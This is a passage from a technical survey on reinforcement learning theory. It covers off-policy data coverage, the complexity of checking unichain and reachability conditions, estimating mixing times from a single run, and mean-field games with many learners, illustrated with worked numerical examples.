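Without coverage, no method can recover the visits of π, because two processes that differ only in the effect of a missing action produce the same data. Some of the visits can still be estimated. Van der Laan and Kallus count visits only until π first takes a state-action pair that the data do not cover. If rewards are nonnegative, the rewards from the counted visits give a lower bound on the value of π. The total weight of these visits measures how much of π the data cover.

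Suppose the data come from the cycling policy started in state 1, and π is the random policy with the same start and $\gamma = 0.9$. The data contain only one action in each of states 1 and 2, so π leaves the covered pairs with probability 1/2 at every step. The counted visits have a total weight of only 0.09. The lower bounds on the shares of states 1 and 2 are 0.063 and 0.028, while the true shares are 0.309 and 0.241. Huang and colleagues instead cap the ratios at every step and discard the excess. This also never overstates a visit probability, and it keeps weakly covered states from contributing most of the noise.

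A learner that can choose $b$ can prevent much of this. Chen, Pacchiano and Paschalidis (2024), in *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation*, first run the target policies briefly, to estimate each visit probability to within ε or a quarter of its true size, whichever is larger. This takes only order $1/\varepsilon$ trajectories. They then choose a mixture of policies that keeps

$$\sum_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi(s,a)^2}{d_b(s,a)}$$

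small for all targets at once. The sum is the average visitation ratio under π, and it is a gentler measure of coverage than the largest ratio. If π spends 0.1% of its time in a pair where the ratio is 100, that pair adds only 0.1 to the sum.

A learner searching for a good policy can also succeed without full coverage. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures coverage by the largest ratio for the optimal policy alone, a much weaker requirement than covering every policy.

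### What each policy has to reach

The main demands fall on the data from $b$.

| Goal | Required of $b$ | Required of π |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted value in every state, from one trajectory | irreducible chain; takes every action that π may take | nothing |
| Discounted visits of π from a given start | data contain every pair that π can reach from there | nothing |
| Long-run visits of π | data contain every pair that π keeps visiting | a single recurrent class |

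In the first row, bounded-time reachability for $b$ is sufficient but stronger than necessary, because $b$ may be periodic. The second row does not require irreducibility. If the learner can restart, $b$ may visit a state only once per trajectory, as long as enough trajectories reach it. In the last row, how fast π mixes also matters, because there is no discounting to limit the effect of errors in the estimated transitions.

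## Checking whether the assumption holds

The error bounds depend on conditions such as bounded-time reachability or a finite mixing time, and most of the bounds also require the constants in those conditions. Anyone who has the transition probabilities can compute whether the conditions hold, though for some conditions this may take too long. A learner with only a trajectory must infer whether they hold from data, and no amount of data is enough without further assumptions.

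### A known process

The check is routine for a single policy. A graph search finds the recurrent classes and their periods, using a graph with an arrow from $i$ to $j$ wherever $P(i,j) > 0$. Powers of $P$ then give the constants. If bounded-time reachability holds at some $T$, it holds at every larger $T$, so squaring $P$ repeatedly until the exponent reaches Wielandt's bound, $(S-1)^2+1$, is enough. With 100 states, this takes 14 squarings. If the result contains a zero, the condition fails at every $T$. Otherwise, a binary search finds the smallest $T$ at which it holds, and δ is the smallest entry of $P^T$.

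If the assumption requires only a single recurrent class, *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) gives an algebraic test. The chain has one recurrent class exactly when replacing the first column of $I - P$ with ones produces an invertible matrix. The cycling policy passes despite being periodic, because the determinant of this matrix is 1. The two-step matrix $P_aP_b$ of a learner that alternates between "always a" and "always b" does not pass, because the determinant is 0.

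A condition on all deterministic policies is harder to check, because there are $A^S$ of them, or about $10^{30}$ for two actions and 100 states. *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* (Tsitsiklis, 2007) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether an MDP is unichain unless P = NP. A policy with two recurrent classes shows that an MDP is not unichain. Such a policy is easy to verify, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3SAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three literals (variables or their negations) to be true.

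The proof turns such a list into an MDP with two hubs, L and R. Each variable has a "true" state, a "false" state and two choice states, one for each hub. The process moves at random from L to one of L's choice states or to a state that represents a clause, and from R to one of R's choice states. In a choice state the policy selects the variable's true or false state, and in a clause state it selects the state of one of the three literals. In every true or false state it selects the next hub.

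The process is at a hub every third step, so a policy has two recurrent classes only if neither hub, L or R, can be reached from the other. Each variable's two choice states must then lead to different states, since a shared state would lead both to the same hub. We set the variable to true if L's choice state leads to its true state. The states that return to L are exactly those of the true literals. Each clause state is reachable from L and must lead back to L, so each clause contains a true literal. Conversely, truth values that satisfy all the clauses give a policy with two recurrent classes. The problem is hard because the random moves out of the hubs require one policy to handle every variable and every clause at once.

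### Cases that are easy

If all transitions are deterministic, the MDP is unichain exactly when every two cycles in its graph share a state, and a polynomial-time algorithm can check this. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) uses this criterion to argue that the unichain condition is too strict. For example, a grid world is never unichain if the agent can stay in place, because each cell then has its own cycle and these cycles share no state.

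When transitions are random, the graph alone is not enough to tell whether the assumption holds. In *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*, Feinberg and Yang give two four-state processes with the same graph, in which each state has, for each of the other three, an action that can lead there. In the first process, every action has a single destination, so a policy can make states 1 and 2 lead only to each other, and likewise states 3 and 4, which gives two recurrent classes. In the second, every action leads to two of the other states with probability 1/2 each. Every recurrent class then has at least three of the four states, so a policy can have only one.

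They also give a fast procedure that works for many applied models. It picks a state $i$ and deletes every action that might lead to it. It then deletes each state that has no actions left, along with every action that might lead there, and repeats this step until no more states can be deleted. The remaining states are those from which some policy can avoid $i$ forever. If none remain, every recurrent class contains $i$, so the MDP is unichain. If some remain, and $i$ is either recurrent under every policy or has an action that always stays there, then some policy has two recurrent classes. In queueing and inventory models, the state with an empty or a full buffer is typically recurrent under every policy.

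A stronger condition, that every policy is irreducible, can be easier to check. It holds exactly when no states survive the same procedure for any choice of $i$, so checking it takes $S$ runs.

| Condition on a known process | Cost of the check |
|---|---|
| One policy satisfies bounded-time reachability | polynomial |
| Every policy is irreducible | polynomial |
| The MDP is unichain | NP-hard |
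| The MDP is communicating or weakly communicating | polynomial |

The procedure gives no answer for the three-state process, where some policy avoids each state, although that process is unichain.

Tsitsiklis argues that weak communication is usually the right condition to check. It makes the best long-run reward independent of the starting state, and when it fails, the best reward depends on the starting state for a range of reward functions. The unichain condition remains useful for problems with caps on costs, where it guarantees that some stationary policy is optimal. Reachability is simpler to check for a learner with an exploration floor, because by (4) it is enough to examine the random policy.

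### An exit too rare to see

Suppose the learner does not know the transition probabilities and has one run of $n$ steps. The true chain is that of the random policy, and we compare it with two chains that have a fourth state. In both, the process moves from each of states 1, 2 and 3 to state 4 with probability $1/(100n)$ per step and otherwise moves as before. In one chain it never leaves state 4, and in the other it leaves with probability $1/(100n)$ per step, going to states 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 1 : 1 : 2.

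| | No exit | Exit without return | Exit with rare return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of state 4 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Bounded-time reachability | T = 2, δ = 1/8 on three states | fails | holds, but δ ≤ T/(100n) |
| Mixing time | 1 | about 139n | about 35n |

A run that starts in state 1 contains no exit with probability at least 0.99, and such a run looks the same in all three chains. The probability that a test based on the run gives a particular answer therefore differs by at most 0.01 between chains. If the test correctly reports "no exit" in 95% of runs of the random policy, it wrongly reports this in at least 94% of runs of the other two chains. A longer run does not solve the problem, because for every $n$ there are chains with a rarer exit.

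A run can still provide evidence against specific constants. For example, if bounded-time reachability holds with $T = 2$ and $\delta = 1/8$, the probability of missing a given state for 46 steps is at most $(7/8)^{23} \approx 0.046$, so a longer absence is evidence against those values. However, frequent visits to every known state do not confirm them.

### Knowledge that removes the problem

The argument needs exits of arbitrarily small probability, so it does not apply when all nonzero transition probabilities have a known lower bound $p_0$. In that case, the probability that a given possible transition does not occur in $m$ departures from its starting state is at most $e^{-p_0 m}$. After $\ln(S^2/\eta)/p_0$ departures from every state, the learner has seen all possible transitions with probability at least $1-\eta$, and a graph search can then determine whether the chain is irreducible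 and aperiodic. For three states, $p_0 = 1/4$ and $\eta = 0.05$, this takes 21 departures from each state.

*Finite-Memory Near-Optimal Learning for Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run Average Reward* points out that, for irreducible, aperiodic chains, the same lower bound also gives constants, namely a large enough $T$ and, as before, $\delta = p_0^T$. However, its formula for $T$ gives too small a value. For a chain that goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to either 1 or 2, the formula gives $T = 2$, but the chain needs $T = 5$. Wielandt's bound is always large enough, and for three states it is also 5.

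These constants are valid but loose. With three states and $p_0 = 1/4$, they give $\delta \ge 1/1024$ and a mixing time of at most 2,365 steps, while the random policy mixes in one step. To learn all transitions, the paper's method also needs a number of random-action episodes that is exponential in the number of states, as one would expect from the combination lock.

Knowing how a system was designed can make the assumption much easier to check. Suppose an operator resets a queue to empty with probability 0.01 at every step, whatever its state. Every row of the transition matrix then gives the empty queue a probability of at least 1%, so the minorization argument bounds the mixing time by 138 steps for any number of states.

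### Estimating the worst-case mixing time

A learner that is willing to assume an irreducible, aperiodic chain on a known list of states can try to estimate how fast it mixes. For reversible chains, the usual route is through the spectral gap $g$, which is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $P$ other than 1. It determines the mixing time up to a logarithm:

$$\Big(\frac1g - 1\Big)\ln 2 \;\le\; t_{\text{mix}} \;\le\; \frac{\ln(4/\mu_{\min})}{g}.$$

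For the two-state chain that switches with probability 0.01, $g = 0.02$ and the limits are 34 and 104 steps. The true value is 35.

*Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári) gave the first confidence interval for $t_{\text{mix}}$ that a learner can compute from a single run without knowing any parameters. The learner first estimates the transition probabilities from transition counts. The accuracy of each estimate depends on the number of visits to the state the transition leaves, which the learner can count, and not on the mixing time. The learner then computes the stationary distribution and eigenvalues of the estimated matrix and bounds how much errors in the matrix could have changed them.

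Reversibility matters for the last step because it lets the learner work with a symmetric matrix. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix move no further than the size of the error, so the interval for $g$ narrows like $1/\sqrt n$, up to a very slowly growing factor. Without reversibility, a general perturbation bound would give a rate of $n^{-1/(2S)}$, where $S$ is the number of states. With ten states, halving the width would then take about a million times as much data instead of four times.

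The interval is consistent with the rare-exit argument. If state 4 is on the learner's list but the run has not visited it, the error bound for its transitions is infinite, and the interval includes every possible mixing time. If state 4 is missing from the list, the interval may be narrow and fail to contain the true mixing time.

No estimator of the gap can avoid waiting for rare states either. Hsu and colleagues compare two chains, each with a common state and a rare one. Both move from the common state to the rare one with probability $p$. From the rare state, the first chain moves with the same probabilities as from the common state, while the second stays with probability 1/2. The first has gap 1 and the second has gap $1/2 + p$, but a run of fewer than $1/(4p)$ steps from the common state misses the rare state with probability at least 3/4. Estimating the gap to within a constant factor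 can therefore take order $1/\mu_{\min}$ steps even if the chain mixes almost immediately. Up to logarithmic factors, order $1/(\mu_{\min}\, g)$ steps are always enough.

Without reversibility the gap between eigenvalues no longer controls the mixing time in this way. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*, instead follow the chain $k$ steps backwards and $k$ steps forwards, which always produces a reversible chain. With $P^*$ for the reversed chain and $g(\cdot)$ for the gap of a matrix, they estimate Paulin's pseudo-spectral gap,

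$$\tilde g = \max_k \frac1k\, g\big((P^*)^k P^k\big), \qquad \frac{1}{2\tilde g} \le t_{\text{mix}} \le \frac{1}{\tilde g}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}} + 2\ln 2 + 1\Big).$$

The chain of "always a" is also Wolfer and Kontorovich's example of why one step is not enough. State 2 can be reached only from state 1, which leads only to state 2, so a step back from state 2 and then a step forward always return to it. The gap for $k = 1$ is therefore zero, although the chain mixes in three steps. The maximum is at $k = 2$ and gives $\tilde g \approx 0.295$, which bounds the mixing time between 1.7 and 12.8 steps. Wolfer and Kontorovich also construct intervals for $\tilde g$ and $\mu_{\min}$ from data alone.

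### The average mixing time

The average mixing time $t^\sharp(\xi)$ is the first $k$ at which $\beta(k)$, the distance from stationarity averaged over starting states drawn from μ, is at most ξ. It never exceeds the worst-case mixing time for the same threshold, and the two are equal if all states are equivalent by symmetry, as in a random walk on a cycle. The average time can be much shorter, because a starting state from which the chain mixes slowly adds little to β if the process is rarely in that state. In the earlier two-state chain, which has a rare state that holds the process for a long time, the worst-case mixing time is 1,384 steps, but β is already 0.002 before the first step, so $t^\sharp(1/4)$ is at most 1.

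The definition must include the threshold because β need not halve at regular intervals from the start. In the same chain, $t^\sharp(0.0002)$ is about 2,300 steps. We therefore can't predict much about when β will be small from knowing that it has fallen below 1/4.

Wolfer and Alquier (2024), in *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time*, estimate $\beta(k)$ from one stationary run, where $\beta(k)$ is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of two states $k$ steps apart and the distribution of two independent draws from μ. They keep every $k$-th state of the run and compare the frequency of each pair of consecutive kept states with the product of the two states' individual frequencies. Their estimate of $t^\sharp(\xi)$ is the first $k$ for which the total difference is small enough.

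With high probability the estimate lies between $t^\sharp(\xi(1+\varepsilon))$ and $t^\sharp(\xi(1-\varepsilon))$ once the run has order

$$\frac{S^2\, t_{\text{mix}}}{\xi^2\varepsilon^2}$$

steps, up to logarithms. There is no factor $1/\mu_{\min}$, because pairs that include a rare state contribute little to β. As Wolfer and Alquier note, estimating the worst-case time does incur that factor, which is prohibitive if the smallest share is exponentially small in the number of states. The constants are again large. For the random policy with $\xi = 1/4$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a failure probability of 5%, the explicit bound is about 65 million steps.

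### Nearly matching lower bounds

In October 2026 Judd and Esposito proved that much of this cost is unavoidable. Their main example is a register of $k$ signs. At every step the process removes the oldest sign and appends a new one, which equals the removed sign with probability $(1+a)/2$ and is its opposite otherwise. Until step $k$, part of the original register remains, so β is at least 1/2. At step $k$, β drops to a value that depends on the bias $a$.

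Two nearly equal biases can put this value on opposite sides of the threshold, so that $t^\sharp(\xi)$ is $k$ in one chain and larger in the other. Each step reveals only one toss of a coin with bias $a$. For $k = 100$, $\xi = 1/4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the biases are about 0.057 and 0.077, and by the normal approximation it takes about 27,000 steps to tell them apart with an error probability of 5% for each. In general, the biases differ by order $\xi\varepsilon/\sqrt k$, so telling them apart takes order $k/(\xi\varepsilon)^2$ steps, while the mixing time is of order $k$.

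The resulting lower bound, $t_{\text{mix}}/(\xi\varepsilon)^2$ times a logarithm of the failure probability, holds for all ξ and ε up to 1/4 if $k$ is large enough. The constant in the proof is about $10^{-17}$, so the bound shows how the required run length scales but is too small to rule out any realistic run length.

It also leaves out the factor $S^2$, which a second family of chains recovers up to a logarithmic factor. These chains rarely move, and information about β is spread over order $S^2$ pairs of states. But this result applies only to $\xi = 1/20$ and to ε of about $10^{-6}$ or less, which is far more accuracy than anyone is likely to want. Whether an estimate to within 10% also needs a factor of $S^2$ remains open.

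### Confidence intervals that need the mixing time

A learner that wants a confidence interval for one state's share might use Paulin's bound (10). With probability at least $1-\eta$, the visit frequency is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{4.5\,t_{\text{mix}}\ln(2/\eta)}{n}}$$

of its expected value. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.05$ this is 0.041 if the mixing time is 1 and 0.24 if it is 35. At 1,000 it is 1.29, which says nothing about a share. The run alone does not tell the learner which of these to report. In the chain with a rare exit and return, a run of this length nearly always looks like one from a chain that mixes in a single step, but the true mixing time is about 350,000 steps.

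Computing the interval therefore requires an upper bound on $t_{\text{mix}}$, which may come from knowledge of the process or from the same data. A point estimate is not enough, because it may be too low. If the bound comes from the same data, the learner can allow a failure probability of η/2 each for the upper confidence limit on $t_{\text{mix}}$ and the frequency, and must add the bias from (7) unless the run is stationary.

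The average mixing time has the same problem. Wolfer and Alquier give a confidence interval for $t^\sharp(\xi)$ whose endpoints a learner can compute, but it is valid only if $n$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the unknown $t_{\text{mix}}$. To use $t^\sharp$ in an error bound for frequencies, the learner also needs an assumption about how fast β decays.

The procedure of Hsu and colleagues bounds state shares more directly, by computing an interval for every $\mu(i)$ from the estimated transitions without using the mixing time. It still assumes that the chain is irreducible and that the list of states is complete.

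### Runs from different starts

The problem is much easier if the learner can restart from states it chooses. By the triangle inequality, if the state distributions from every pair of starting states are within 1/4 of each other after $t$ steps, then $t_{\text{mix}} \le t$. For the random policy, about 2,100 runs from each of the three states are enough to estimate all these distances simultaneously to within 0.1 with probability 95%. At $t = 5$ the true distances are at most 1/32, so the estimates stay below 0.15 and the learner can conclude that $t_{\text{mix}} \le 5$. This takes about 32,000 steps, compared with 65 million for the guaranteed estimate of $t^\sharp$ from a single run.

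If runs from different starting states are distributed clearly differently at time $t$, that is good evidence that the chain has not mixed by then. If they agree, that is evidence only about the starting states the learner has tried. In the chain with the rare exit and return, runs from states 1, 2 and 3 agree after a few steps, but all of them miss state 4. A few runs from state 4 would reveal the slow mixing, since nearly all of them would still be there at the end. But a learner can start in state 4 only if it knows that the state exists and can put the process there.

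The learner can miss a policy's period if it compares visit frequencies rather than the states at each time step. Under the cycling policy, runs that start in states 1 and 2 are never in the same state at the same time, but their visit frequencies agree in the long run.

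## Many learners in one population: when the guarantee carries over

So far the transition probabilities have stayed fixed, even when the learner changed its policy. But for a driver choosing a route, the transition probabilities depend on how many other drivers are on each road. When the others move or learn, these probabilities change, so the states the driver visited earlier may have been sampled from probabilities that no longer hold. A guarantee for one learner carries over only if there is a limit on how much the others can change its transition probabilities.

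### The game and its mean field

Suppose $N$ learners share the same states, actions and rules. Let $\hat\mu_t(s)$ be the fraction of them in state $s$ at time $t$. A learner that takes action $a$ in state $s$ moves to $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a, \hat\mu_t)$, and its reward may also depend on $\hat\mu_t$. Given the current states, the learners move independently. The game is symmetric because the rules are the same for everyone, and anonymous because other learners affect a learner only through how many are in each state. Each learner observes only its own state, action and reward.

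For a population distribution μ, let $P_{\pi,\mu}$ be the transition matrix of one learner that follows policy π while the population is distributed as μ. If everyone follows π, the expected distribution one step later is

$$\Gamma_\pi(\mu) = \mu P_{\pi,\mu}.$$

With infinitely many learners, the random fluctuations vanish and the population follows this rule exactly. Its distribution is then the mean field, an idea that two groups of mathematicians introduced to game theory in 2006 and 2007. A stable distribution $\mu_\pi$ satisfies $\Gamma_\pi(\mu_\pi) = \mu_\pi$ and is stationary for the chain $P_{\pi,\mu_\pi}$, in which the population distribution is held fixed at $\mu_\pi$.

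The three-state process becomes such a game if crowding pushes learners out of state 3. Let a learner leave that state with probability $1/2 + 0.1\,\mu(3)$ instead of 1/2, with everything else unchanged. If all learners start in state 3, each leaves with probability 0.6 at the first step. If everyone follows the random policy and a share $x$ of a very large population is in state 3, the next share is

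$$\frac{1-x}{2} + x\left(\frac12 - 0.1x\right) = \frac12 - 0.1x^2 .$$

This settles at 0.477, so the mean field is (0.261, 0.261, 0.477), compared with (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) without crowding.

If all policies are fixed, the joint state of all $N$ learners forms an ordinary Markov chain, and the earlier theorems apply to it. But this chain has $S^N$ states. If 100 learners don't interact and each satisfies bounded-time reachability with $\delta = 1/8$, the joint chain is only guaranteed to satisfy it with $\delta = 8^{-100}$, or about $10^{-90}$, so a useful condition has to concern each learner's own state.

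### Four conditions

*Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and colleagues, 2023) gives such a condition and uses it to analyse learning from one uninterrupted run. The learners can change their policies, but they cannot reset the population or place it in a chosen distribution, which earlier methods required them to do.

They first assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz, meaning that small changes in the population cause proportionally small changes in the transition probabilities:

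$$\|p(\cdot \mid s,a,\mu) - p(\cdot \mid s',a',\mu')\|_1 \le K_\mu \|\mu-\mu'\|_1 + K_s \mathbf 1\{s \ne s'\} + K_a \mathbf 1\{a \ne a'\}.$$

Rewards satisfy a similar bound. The constant $K_\mu$ measures how strongly the population affects a single learner, and is 0.1 in the process with crowding.

The population must also settle. Yardim and colleagues show that one step multiplies the L1 distance between two populations under the same policy by at most

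$$L_{\text{pop}} = \frac{K_s + K_a}{2} + K_\mu ,$$

and they assume that this is below 1. Every policy then has exactly one stable distribution, which an infinite population approaches geometrically.

This requirement is strict. The three-state process has $K_s = K_a = 2$ because some of its moves are deterministic and lead to different states, so $L_{\text{pop}}$ is at least 2 even if the learners ignore each other. For a fixed policy, however, the proofs only require $\Gamma_\pi$ to be a contraction. Under the random policy, the rows of the transition matrix are at most 1/2 apart in total variation, and crowding adds 0.1, so the contraction factor is at most 0.6. The calculations below use 0.6.

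The third assumption is an exploration floor $p_{\inf}$ that every policy update preserves. The learners obtain it from a regulariser, which adds to the reward a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. With an entropy bonus, the gain from making a very rare action slightly more likely is so large that no update reduces that action's probability to zero.

The last assumption, "sufficient mixing", is bounded-time reachability for a population. For any policy with the floor and any joint start, there are $T_{\text{mix}}$ and $\delta_{\text{mix}} > 0$ such that every learner $i$ and state $s'$ satisfy

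$$\Pr\big(s^i_{T_{\text{mix}}} = s' \mid s^1_0, \dots, s^N_0\big) \ge \delta_{\text{mix}} .$$

Despite its subscript, $T_{\text{mix}}$ corresponds to $T$ in bounded-time reachability and not to the mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$.

### The order of the quantifiers

As written, the condition allows $T_{\text{mix}}$ and $\delta_{\text{mix}}$ to depend on the policy and the joint start. The proofs require one pair that holds for every policy and joint start, because they divide time into blocks of equal length and use the same constants after every policy update.

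The constants must also not deteriorate as $N$ grows, and the condition doesn't guarantee this. In one example game with three states, every learner moves to state 3 with probability $0.1\,|\mu(1) - \mu(2)|$ and otherwise to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. These probabilities don't depend on the learner's own state or action, so $K_s = K_a = 0$. Since $K_\mu = 0.2$, the population contracts, and its stable distribution is (1/2, 1/2, 0). In a finite population, chance makes the numbers in states 1 and 2 slightly unequal, so every learner can reach state 3 within two steps from any joint start. The game therefore satisfies all four assumptions for every $N$, but $\delta_{\text{mix}}$ is only about $0.08/\sqrt N$. An error term of order $1/(\delta_{\text{mix}}^2\sqrt N)$ then grows like $\sqrt N$ instead of vanishing.

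Yardim and colleagues say that irreducibility and aperiodicity imply sufficient mixing. That is true of one fixed chain. In a population, it is not enough for the chain $P_{\pi,\mu}$ to have both properties at every fixed μ, because μ changes as the learners move. Suppose that in the original three-state process the crowd overrides the learners' choices. Whatever a learner chooses, its move follows action a with probability

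$$w = \frac{1 + \mu(1) - \mu(2)}{2}$$

and action b otherwise. At any fixed μ, a learner's chain is that of a policy that takes a with probability $w$ in every state, which is irreducible and aperiodic. But if all learners start in state 1, then $w = 1$ and they all move to state 2. There $w = 0$, so they all return to state 1. No learner ever reaches state 3, and an exploration floor does not help because the choice of action has no effect. This is the earlier failure of alternating between "always a" and "always b", except that here the population does the switching.

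The second assumption excludes this example because its population does not contract. With contraction, the claim holds in part. A large population comes close to $\mu_\pi$ from any joint start, and each learner's transitions then stay close to those of the fixed chain $P_{\pi,\mu_\pi}$. If that chain is irreducible and aperiodic, one pair of constants works for all sufficiently large $N$. In the game where only chance imbalances lead to state 3, the fixed chain never visits state 3, so this argument does not apply.

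### A condition that does not depend on the number of learners

A simpler condition works for every $N$ and does not need contraction. Suppose that some matrix $B$ with nonnegative entries is a lower bound on the random policy's transition probabilities, whatever the population does:

$$\frac1A \sum_a p(s' \mid s,a,\mu) \ge B(s,s') \quad \text{for all } s, s' \text{ and } \mu .$$

Suppose also that every entry of the matrix power $B^T$ is at least $\beta > 0$. For a learner with an exploration floor, the argument behind (4) then gives

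$$\Pr\big(s^i_{t+T} = s' \mid \text{history up to } t\big) \ge (p_{\inf} A)^T \beta . \tag{14}$$

The other learners affect this probability only through μ, and $B$ allows for every μ. The bound therefore holds for any number of learners and any joint start, even if they all change their policies at every step.

Applying the floor to the joint chain would give a much worse factor, $(p_{\inf}A)^{NT}$, because a path of the whole population involves $NT$ choices.

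For the process with crowding, the smallest possible value of each entry gives

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 0 & 1/2 \\ 1/4 & 1/4 & 2/5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.375 & 0.125 & 0.45 \\ 0.125 & 0.375 & 0.45 \\ 0.225 & 0.225 & 0.41 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last row of $B$ sums to only 0.9 because its entries reach their minimum at different population distributions. The smallest entry of $B^2$ is 1/8, so if everyone follows the random policy, sufficient mixing holds with $T_{\text{mix}} = 2$ and $\delta_{\text{mix}} = 1/8$, the same constants as for a single learner without crowding. With a floor of 0.05, the bound is again 0.00125.

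Weak coupling guarantees such a matrix. Two population distributions differ by at most 2 in L1 distance, so no transition probability can change by more than $K_\mu$. If the random policy satisfies bounded-time reachability at one fixed distribution, and $K_\mu$ is smaller than the policy's smallest positive transition probability at that distribution, then every transition that is possible there remains possible at any other distribution. In the three-state process that smallest probability is 1/4, so any coupling with $K_\mu < 1/4$ is weak enough.

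The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails whenever a state becomes unreachable at some population distribution, even if the population never comes near that distribution. In the example where the crowd overrides the learners, the first two rows of the best lower bound contain only zeros.

### How close one learner comes to the mean field

Let learner $i$ follow $\pi^i$, choose any reference policy π, and write Δ for the average over all learners of $\|\pi^i - \pi\|_1$, the largest L1 difference in action probabilities in any state. Yardim and colleagues bound the distance between one learner's state probabilities at time $t$ and the mean field of π:

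$$\big\|\Pr(s^i_t = \cdot) - \mu_\pi\big\|_1 \le C\rho^t + \frac{2K_\mu T_{\text{mix}}}{\delta_{\text{mix}}^2}\sqrt{\frac{2S}{N}} + \frac{K_a K_\mu T_{\text{mix}}}{\delta_{\text{mix}}^2}\,\Delta + \frac{K_a T_{\text{mix}}}{\delta_{\text{mix}}}\,\|\pi^i - \pi\|_1 . \tag{15}$$

The first term is the influence of the start. Its rate is

$$\rho = \max\big\{L_{\text{pop}},\; (1-\delta_{\text{mix}})^{1/T_{\text{mix}}}\big\},$$

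so it depends on whichever forgets its start more slowly, the population or the individual learner. The second term comes from chance fluctuations in a finite population. The last two allow for learners with different policies, and they are zero if everyone follows π.

The proof extends the minorization argument. Over each block of $T_{\text{mix}}$ steps, the learner's transition matrix contains a common part of weight $\delta_{\text{mix}}$ whose rows all equal $\mu_\pi$. If the population stayed at $\mu_\pi$, a learner with distribution $\mu_\pi$ would keep that distribution. Since the population moves, each step can shift the learner's distribution away from $\mu_\pi$ by at most $K_\mu$ times the population's distance from $\mu_\pi$. Each later block shrinks these errors to at most $1-\delta_{\text{mix}}$ of their size, so they add up to about $T_{\text{mix}}/\delta_{\text{mix}}$ times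 the error from one step.

It remains to bound the population's distance from $\mu_\pi$. Given their current states, the learners move independently, so one step adds an expected fluctuation of at most $\sqrt{2S/N}$. Contraction reduces earlier fluctuations by a factor $L_{\text{pop}}$ at each step. If everyone follows π, this gives

$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\mu_t - \mu_\pi\|_1 \le \frac{1}{1-L_{\text{pop}}}\sqrt{\frac{2S}{N}} + 2L_{\text{pop}}^t . \tag{16}$$

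The learner's next move depends on the population's distribution given the learner's own state. Yardim and colleagues therefore divide the average error by the probability of that state, which is at least $\delta_{\text{mix}}$. This division gives the second factor of $1/\delta_{\text{mix}}$ in (15).

### The bound in numbers

For the random policy with crowding, $T_{\text{mix}} = 2$, $\delta_{\text{mix}} = 1/8$, $S = 3$ and $K_\mu = 0.1$. The finite-population term is

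$$\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 2}{(1/8)^2}\sqrt{\frac{6}{N}} \approx \frac{63}{\sqrt N},$$

so reducing it to 0.1 takes nearly 400,000 learners. The term as stated also leaves out the factor $1/(1-L_{\text{pop}})$ that appears in (16). Restoring it multiplies the term by 2.5 and brings the number to about 2.5 million.

One learner is enough. A lone learner is the whole population, so whenever it is in state 3, it leaves with probability 0.6. Its long-run shares are (0.273, 0.273, 0.455), an L1 distance of 0.045 from the mean field. With $N > 1$ learners, the distance is about $0.046/N$.

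| Calculation for the random policy with crowding | Learners for an L1 error of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Finite-population term of (15), as stated | 393,000 |
| The same with the missing factor | 2.5 million |
| Bound (16) with symmetry | 3,750 |
| Exact long-run shares | 1 |

The third row uses the fact that if all learners follow the same policy and start in the same state, each learner's state probabilities equal the expected population distribution. Their distance from $\mu_\pi$ is then at most the expected distance in (16), which contains neither $T_{\text{mix}}$ nor $\delta_{\text{mix}}$. So much of the penalty in (15) comes from allowing arbitrary joint starts and from treating the learner's own state as if it could be very informative about the population.

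The remaining gap arises because fluctuations above and below the mean field largely cancel in a learner's state probabilities. The Lipschitz assumption alone does not guarantee this cancellation. If learners leave state 3 with probability $1/2 + 0.1\,|\mu(3) - 1/2|$, fluctuations in either direction make them more likely to leave, and for large $N$ the distance is about $0.04/\sqrt N$. The rate $1/\sqrt N$ in (15) therefore cannot be improved for this class of games, but the constant is more than a thousand times too large for this example.

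The population's distribution at a single moment is noisier than a learner's state probabilities. With crowding, its expected L1 distance from the mean field is about $1.1/\sqrt N$ under the normal approximation, so an average distance of 0.1 requires about 120 learners. This is the relevant distance if a reward depends sharply on how many other learners are present.

The geometric term is also loose. Here $\rho = 0.935$ and $C = 218$, so the term falls below 0.1 only after 116 steps. In a large population that starts in state 1, the actual distance falls below 0.1 after four steps. Small differences between policies also add a lot to the bound. If one learner's action probabilities differ by 0.01 in L1 distance from the random policy that all the others follow, the last term of (15) adds 0.32 for that learner.

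### Waiting between updates

To improve its policy, a learner estimates the value of taking each action in each state. Yardim and colleagues do this with a version of TD learning from Kotsalis, Lan and Li. All learners keep their policies fixed, take a number of steps without updating their estimates, make one TD update from the latest transition, and repeat. These steps between updates give the population time to settle and make successive updates nearly independent.

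This is the thinning described earlier, and it discards just as much data. Peng's analysis of TD learning for a single learner needs no waiting, but it assumes fixed transition probabilities. In a population, the early transitions after a policy change come from a different process than later ones, so using them would add bias.

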